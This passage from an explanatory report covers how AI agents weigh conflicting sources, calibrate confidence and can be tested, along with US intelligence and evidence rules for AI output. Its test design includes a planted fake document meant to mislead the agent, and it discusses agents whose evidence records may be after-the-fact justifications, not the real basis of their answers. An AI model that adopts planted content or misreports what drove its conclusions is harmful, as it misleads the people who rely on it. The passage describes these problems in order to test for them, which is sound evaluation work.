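Friedman also found a bias towards accepting whatever the question proposed. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. A developer can run the same check on an agent by asking in one session how likely it is that Norvale stopped, and in another how likely it is that Norvale kept running.

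### What models state when passages conflict

In *Synthetic Web*, the models stayed highly confident when a planted article led them to wrong answers. Ordinary retrieval also produces overconfidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four small open models answer questions from Wikipedia passages and state how sure they were. Each model's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged more than 0.4 across four sets of questions, and earlier researchers had considered anything above 0.25 unsatisfactory.

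To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, alone or with two other passages. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer raised calibration error the most. The models made more mistakes but were about as confident as before. Adding irrelevant passages made them more confident. They seemed to respond to the amount of text rather than to the evidence in it.

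The researchers then wrote three rules. A model should rely on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other, ignore irrelevant passages, and rely on its own knowledge when no passage helps. Putting the rules in the prompt lowered average ECE across the four models from 0.41 to 0.35. Training the models on about 2,000 examples of reasoning that followed the rules lowered it to 0.30, which is still poor. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

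The first rule is reasonable for general knowledge but unsuitable for Norvale, because the model learned nothing in training about what happened on 3 March. Ignoring all the conflicting passages would leave the model with its starting estimate of 20%. When sources conflict, the agent should lower its confidence but still weigh them.

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) measure two kinds of confidence in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They first ask the model whether a document contains enough information to answer the question. Then, as the model writes, they measure how clearly that document points to the next word. The combination worked best on average among the methods they compared. Neither measure tests whether the document is true, so D6 could do well on both because it answers the Norvale question clearly and completely.

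### Zadeh's example

A system can calculate its uncertainty from the documents instead of asking a model how sure it is. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the system divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers for each source and can leave some of it uncommitted. Uncommitted weight represents ignorance and does not count against any answer. Dempster's rule, the classical way to combine two sources, multiplies their weights, discards the products where the sources conflict, and rescales the rest to total 1.

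The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed how badly this can go wrong. One doctor gives a weight of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis (0.99)** | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| **First doctor: tumour (0.01)** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, agreement |

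The conflict adds up to 0.9999. After the rule discards it, only the 0.0001 for a tumour remains, and rescaling turns this into 1. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought that very unlikely.

The result arises because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no weight and left no room for being wrong. Suppose each moves 0.01 from their preferred diagnosis to the uncommitted share. Dempster's rule then gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion, 0.015 to a tumour and 0.005 uncommitted. Allowing each source a small chance of being unreliable removes the absurd certainty, but the rule still hides most of the conflict, because it leaves almost nothing uncommitted even though the doctors disagree about nearly everything.

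### Keeping the conflict as uncertainty

*EvidentialRAG*, which Hossain and colleagues published in July 2026, moves some or all of the conflict (60% by default) to the uncommitted share. With the doctors' adjusted weights, the system would leave 0.59 uncommitted and give about 0.20 each to meningitis and concussion, and less than 0.01 to a tumour. It answers directly if the uncommitted share is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if the share is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if it is 0.65 or higher.

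The researchers compared different ways of handling conflict on ambiguous questions from the CRAG benchmark:

| Treatment of conflict | Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts handled properly | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded (Dempster's rule) | 45.6% | 31.2% | 0.195 |
| 60% moved to uncommitted | 34.8% | 51.2% | 0.122 |
| All moved to uncommitted | 35.2% | 49.8% | 0.128 |

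A response handled a conflict properly if it acknowledged the disagreement, summarised the competing claims and avoided unjustified certainty. It clearly helped to keep the conflict, but the choice between 60% and 100% made little difference. On ordinary CRAG questions, the system gave an exactly correct answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the best alternative. The drawback was that it abstained on more of the ambiguous questions, 39.2% compared with 25.1% for that alternative.

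The tests used Llama 3 models from 2024. A language model did most of the grading, though people checked 200 responses. The system treats every document as equally reliable and counts reworded copies as extra support, so if D2, D3 and D4 each gave 0.9 to a stoppage and left 0.1 uncommitted, the combined weight for a stoppage would be 0.999. The agent would have to merge copies and grade sources before combining the evidence.

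Another weakness of the equations is that their result depends on the order of the documents. Suppose two independent documents each give 0.9 to "stopped", a third gives 0.9 to "kept running", and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. With the default setting, the final uncommitted share is 0.54 if the dissenting document comes last, so the system explains the disagreement. If the dissenting document comes first or second, the share is 0.19 and the system answers that production stopped. This is because later agreement can reduce the weight that an earlier conflict left uncommitted. A developer could avoid the problem by combining all the documents before moving any conflict.

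### Why one number is not enough

Even with a better formula, a single uncertainty score cannot distinguish strong evidence on both sides from a lack of evidence. If two documents give 0.9 to opposite answers and the system moves all the conflict to the uncommitted share, each answer ends up with 0.09 and 0.82 is uncommitted. A single vague document that gives 0.09 to each answer and leaves the rest uncommitted produces the same result.

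If two good sources contradict each other, the agent should look for evidence that could show which is wrong, and tell the reader about both sources. If it has found only a vague document, it should search more widely or report that it found almost nothing. Hossain and colleagues' system does not give a definite answer in either case because its uncommitted share is above 0.65.

The system does calculate the average conflict between pairs of documents, which would be 0.81 for the two contradictory documents and zero when there is only one. But it uses this figure only for diagnosis, not to choose a response. Using both numbers would let it tell the two cases apart.

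A confidence level has the same limitation, because "low confidence" could mean that the evidence is contradictory, scarce or easy to overturn. The Norvale agent should therefore always state the reason after the label. In this case, the reason is that nobody has checked whether the plant was running on its own generators.

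## Testing the procedure and answering for its results

Every step of the procedure takes time or money, and some steps can make answers worse, as the verification prompt did when it left readers without a top pick. The same instruction often helped one model and harmed another, so results from other systems are a limited guide. Developers therefore have to test the procedure on the system that will use it.

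### Four conditions

The developer runs the same questions with and without the procedure, keeping the model, search tool and documents unchanged. The questions should cover four conditions, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another. For example, a system that rejected every source would resist every planted document but fail on questions where its sources agreed.

The Norvale documents can illustrate all four. Suppose the operator believes its denial and someone invented D6. The agent knows neither fact, so its likelihood ratios stay the same.

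| Condition | Documents | Right probability of a stoppage | Mistake to look for | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | D2, D5 | 89% | Warning of a conflict that doesn't exist | Share of reports with a false warning |
| Sources honestly conflict | D1, D2, D5 | 84% | Leaving out the operator's denial | Share of real conflicts that the reports mention |
| Reports are copied | D1–D5 | 84% | Answering 98.8% because the copies counted separately | Change in the stated probability when the copies are added |
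| A document is planted | D1, D2, D5, D6 | 84% | Answering 35% because D6 passed as a real report | False-conclusion adoption rate |

With only D2 and D5, the odds are 1/4 × 4 × 8 = 8, or a probability of 89%. The operator's denial lowers this to 84%, and neither the copies nor the planted page should change it further.

In every condition, the developer should measure accuracy, calibration (for which the Brier score is a good measure), the number of searches, the amount of text the models process and the time the user waits. The developer should also count the true claims that the system reports without the procedure but omits with it. To detect these omissions, the test needs some genuine reports that look suspicious, such as an accurate account on a new website.

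A real test needs many questions with known answers. The developer can invent them, as Shah and Ozgur did, or base them on events that happened after the model was trained. If the questions are about whether factories stopped production, roughly half the factories should have kept running. Otherwise a system that accepted every report of a stoppage would look accurate.

A procedure usually makes the model read and write more, which might improve its answers whatever the steps are. To control for this, a third version of the system can get the same amount of extra processing but only a general instruction to check its work. Graders shouldn't know which version produced an answer, and ideally they should see only the conclusion, because a table of evidence would reveal that the procedure was used. GPT-4o seemed to favour *ConflictRAG*'s annotated answers when it graded them.

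### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the system adopts a planted falsehood in 60% of its reports, and the developer hopes the procedure will cut this to 40%. With too few runs, chance could hide a real improvement of that size or create the appearance of one when the procedure has no effect.

Statisticians usually set two limits. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. On the normal distribution, these limits correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two adoption rates, the number of runs needed in each of two independent groups is approximately

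*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 60% to 40%, this is

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 94

so the test needs about 94 runs with the procedure and 94 without it. Smaller effects need far more. A fall from 60% to 50% takes about 385 runs in each group, and a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530.

Running the same questions with and without the procedure can reduce these numbers, because pairing removes the variation in difficulty between questions. Suppose the procedure prevents adoption on 25% of questions and causes it on 5%, again a net fall of 20 points. The 0.48 in the calculation becomes 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.2² = 0.26, so the test needs about 51 questions. Each question runs twice, for a total of 102 runs instead of 188.

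Repeating a few questions many times is a poor substitute for testing more questions. The formula for dependent reports applies here too. If the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.5, five runs are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent runs, so running 20 questions five times each gives 100 runs that are worth only about 33 independent runs.

The developer should choose the main comparison before starting. Six measures under four conditions make 24 comparisons, and if the procedure had no effect, about one of them would still look significant by chance at the 5% level. Even if the procedure loses no useful claims in 94 independent chances, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 3%.

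### Whether the answer depended on the evidence

A system can produce a complete conflict record, sensible grades and a tidy table of hypotheses, yet reach its answer some other way. Like a completed ACH table, the record may be a justification written afterwards, and a reviewer who reads only the record can't tell whether it is.

Removing a document can reveal it. The developer deletes one item, runs the system again and compares the change in the answer with the change that the record implies. For Norvale, the likelihood ratios imply these results:

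| Change to the six documents | Probability of a stoppage |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Remove D1 | 89% |
| Remove D2 and its copies, D3 and D4 | 57% |
| Remove only D3 and D4 | 84% |
| Remove D5 | 40% |
| Remove D6 | 84% |
| Replace D5 with data that show no fall in power | 13% |

For the last row, we also assume that power draw falls this far in 80% of stoppages and in 10% of cases without one. A fall then has the ratio of 8 used so far, and the absence of a fall has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. Changing a document's content in this way is often a stronger test than deleting the document, because the system has to respond to contrary evidence instead of a gap.

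If the agent still answers 84% without the grid data, it did not use the data in the way its record describes. If removing D6 raises its answer, the page was influencing the agent even though the agent recorded giving it no weight.

Copies can spoil the check. If the developer removes D2 but leaves D3 and D4, the workers' quotations are still there, and the answer should stay at about 84%. That wouldn't show that the agent had ignored the newspaper. So the developer should remove a whole chain of copies together. The agent must also work from a saved set of documents during the test, or it might search again and find a replacement.

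Models give slightly different answers each time, so one run of each version isn't enough. Suppose the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3 points. A fall from 84% to 40% would then be easy to detect, but a rise from 84% to 89% could still be chance.

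An agent can pass the check and still give a wrong answer, because it may have misread the grid data it relied on. The check shows only whether the record describes what influenced the answer, so the comparison with known answers is still needed to test accuracy.

### Grading AI output against ICD 203

McMahon's 2024 report for Harvard's Belfer Center was an early attempt to turn the American analytic standards into tests for AI. He chose two of the nine tradecraft standards because they suited a simple trial with an AI tool and a sample set of documents, and he wrote criteria for an experiment he recommended.

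The standard on separating information from judgement requires the tool to cite its sources so that an analyst can recreate the finding. The tool must also make clear what it took directly from a document, and keep its assumptions consistent unless new information changes them. In McMahon's surveillance example, a developer can add a report establishing that the driver was not the suspect, then run the tool again to check that it revises its conclusion. The standard on alternatives requires the tool to offer a plausible rival explanation and say why it is less persuasive than the main one.

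A program can check whether a quotation appears in the cited document, but deciding whether a rival explanation is plausible takes judgement, and human graders disagree. In the experiment by Marcoci and colleagues, a single rater's reliability was 0.37. The standard formula for averaging raters suggests that averaging the scores of about seven such raters would raise reliability to 0.8. A developer who used one language model as the judge would have to measure its reliability too, for example by comparing its scores with a panel's.

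The US Air Force has also posed compliance as a research question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks how to verify that a language model's work is objective, independent of political considerations and traceable to its sources. The intelligence staff who submitted the question note that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may invent sources. They add that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

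A developer could answer part of this question by swapping inputs. To test political independence, they could tell the Norvale agent in half the runs that the minister who will read the report hopes the plant kept running, which should not change the answer. Removing documents tests traceability, and repeating a question measures how much the answers vary. These tests don't give a complete score against ICD 203, and neither does the large experiment by Zhong and colleagues, whose judges rated the quality of hypotheses, not compliance with the standards.

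### Who answers for an AI-assisted finding

McMahon argues that human analysts must remain responsible for their assessments, and that ICD 203 should be updated to reflect AI. ODNI instead put the principle of responsibility in a separate directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505. The directive, which took effect on 17 January 2025, makes intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI.

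Several other provisions make this responsibility more practical:

- Staff must be able to review and challenge AI-derived findings, and to reject or replace them.
- Agencies must audit their AI periodically and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance.
- They must be able to trace data from inputs to outputs as far as practicable.
- They must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.
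- Where relevant, AI systems must allow analysts to meet ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in ICD 206.

The traceability requirement matters most here because an analyst can hardly answer for a conclusion without knowing what it is based on. But the requirement applies only "as far as practicable", which leaves room for systems that trace very little. The directive also mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asked a free chatbot about Norvale might therefore fall outside most of ICD 505, though ICD 203 would still apply to the finished assessment.

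ODNI later made technical amendments to the directive to reflect executive orders of 20 January 2025. The amended version is in ODNI's online archive and has no notice of repeal, which is weak evidence that it was still in force at the end of 2026. Its rules on risk build on a presidential memorandum of October 2024 that a later administration could replace.

### Citing an AI tool

The intelligence agencies also have a citation standard for public and commercial information, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01). ODNI signed this version on 2 December 2024, according to Federal News Network. The official record of its release, *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025), followed in March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists includes this version in its list of directives, but that doesn't confirm that it is still in force.

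The 2017 version did not mention AI. As Pangea Research explains, the new one requires analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. A model's results can vary with its version, prompt and settings, so a useful citation records these. When a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data, where the data are hosted and what anyone changed. ICD 206's one-year rule for keeping records of pages that may change also applies here.

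For Norvale, the agent's report would give the model, its version, the prompt and the date of the search. A citation of D3 would identify the regional newspaper as the origin of the story. Pangea Research describes the standard as treating AI tools as sources. This is a sensible way to decide what a citation should include, but it could mislead someone who counts sources. The newspaper's story and a model's summary of it are still one report of a stoppage, even if both are cited.

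### Proposed Rule 707

A different concern in American courts is whether a party can put an AI system's conclusion before a jury without calling anyone who can explain it. When a testifying expert relies on AI, Rule 702 already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The standard is less clear when the witness merely operated the system. Furman's report for the federal committee on evidence rules gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the program works.

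The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap, then revised it in May 2026. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces an early wording that differs slightly from the version released for public comment.

| | Version for public comment, 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
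| Test | The four conditions of Rule 702 | The same four conditions, written out in the rule |
| Need for an expert | Not stated | Ordinarily required, but a court may accept other proof of reliability "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Warning to the other side | Not stated | Reasonable notice, so that the other side can prepare a response |
| Exception | Output of simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

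According to the draft's commentary, a judge would examine whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge would also consider whether the output can be reproduced or audited, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. An expert may be able to overcome this objection with validation studies that show a low error rate, so a well-designed test could decide whether the evidence is admitted.

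Suppose the Norvale customer sues the operator and offers the agent's answer of 84% as evidence. Under the revised draft, the customer would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. Even a good expert would struggle to meet the requirement for sufficient facts, because the prior odds and likelihood ratios were assumptions. The customer would do better to offer the grid data and call the two workers as witnesses.

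### The dispute over the rule

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which support proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

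Opponents object to the proposed rule for different reasons. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association considers it redundant because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. That objection is weak when the witness merely presses a button and isn't offered as an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated" includes technologies other than AI, and that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The revised draft addresses the first complaint. The law professor Andrea Roth replied to the second that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

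Testing the evidence is harder after the judge admits it, because a lawyer can't cross-examine a program in front of the jury as they could a human expert. The draft's commentary suggests that the judge tell jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to question. The revised draft reduces this difficulty by normally requiring an expert to establish reliability, but it would still allow a party to present the output to the jury without one.

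Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his abstract, in which he points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, though the officer generally couldn't repeat the same accusation from an absent person. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit.

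The committee thought hearsay was a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which a program can't undergo. The hearsay rule already has exceptions for people who can't testify, which weakens this objection. But some of these exceptions, such as the one for statements against the speaker's own interests, depend on human motives that have no clear equivalent in a language model.

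### Status at the end of 2026

Rule 707 is not in force. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek comments, with the Justice Department opposed, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On 7 May, the committee agreed that its revised draft would need a second round of public comment but decided not to start one yet. It planned to hear from specialists in AI and law first, and scheduled a symposium for October.

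Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, federal judges have to use the existing rules to assess AI output offered without an expert.
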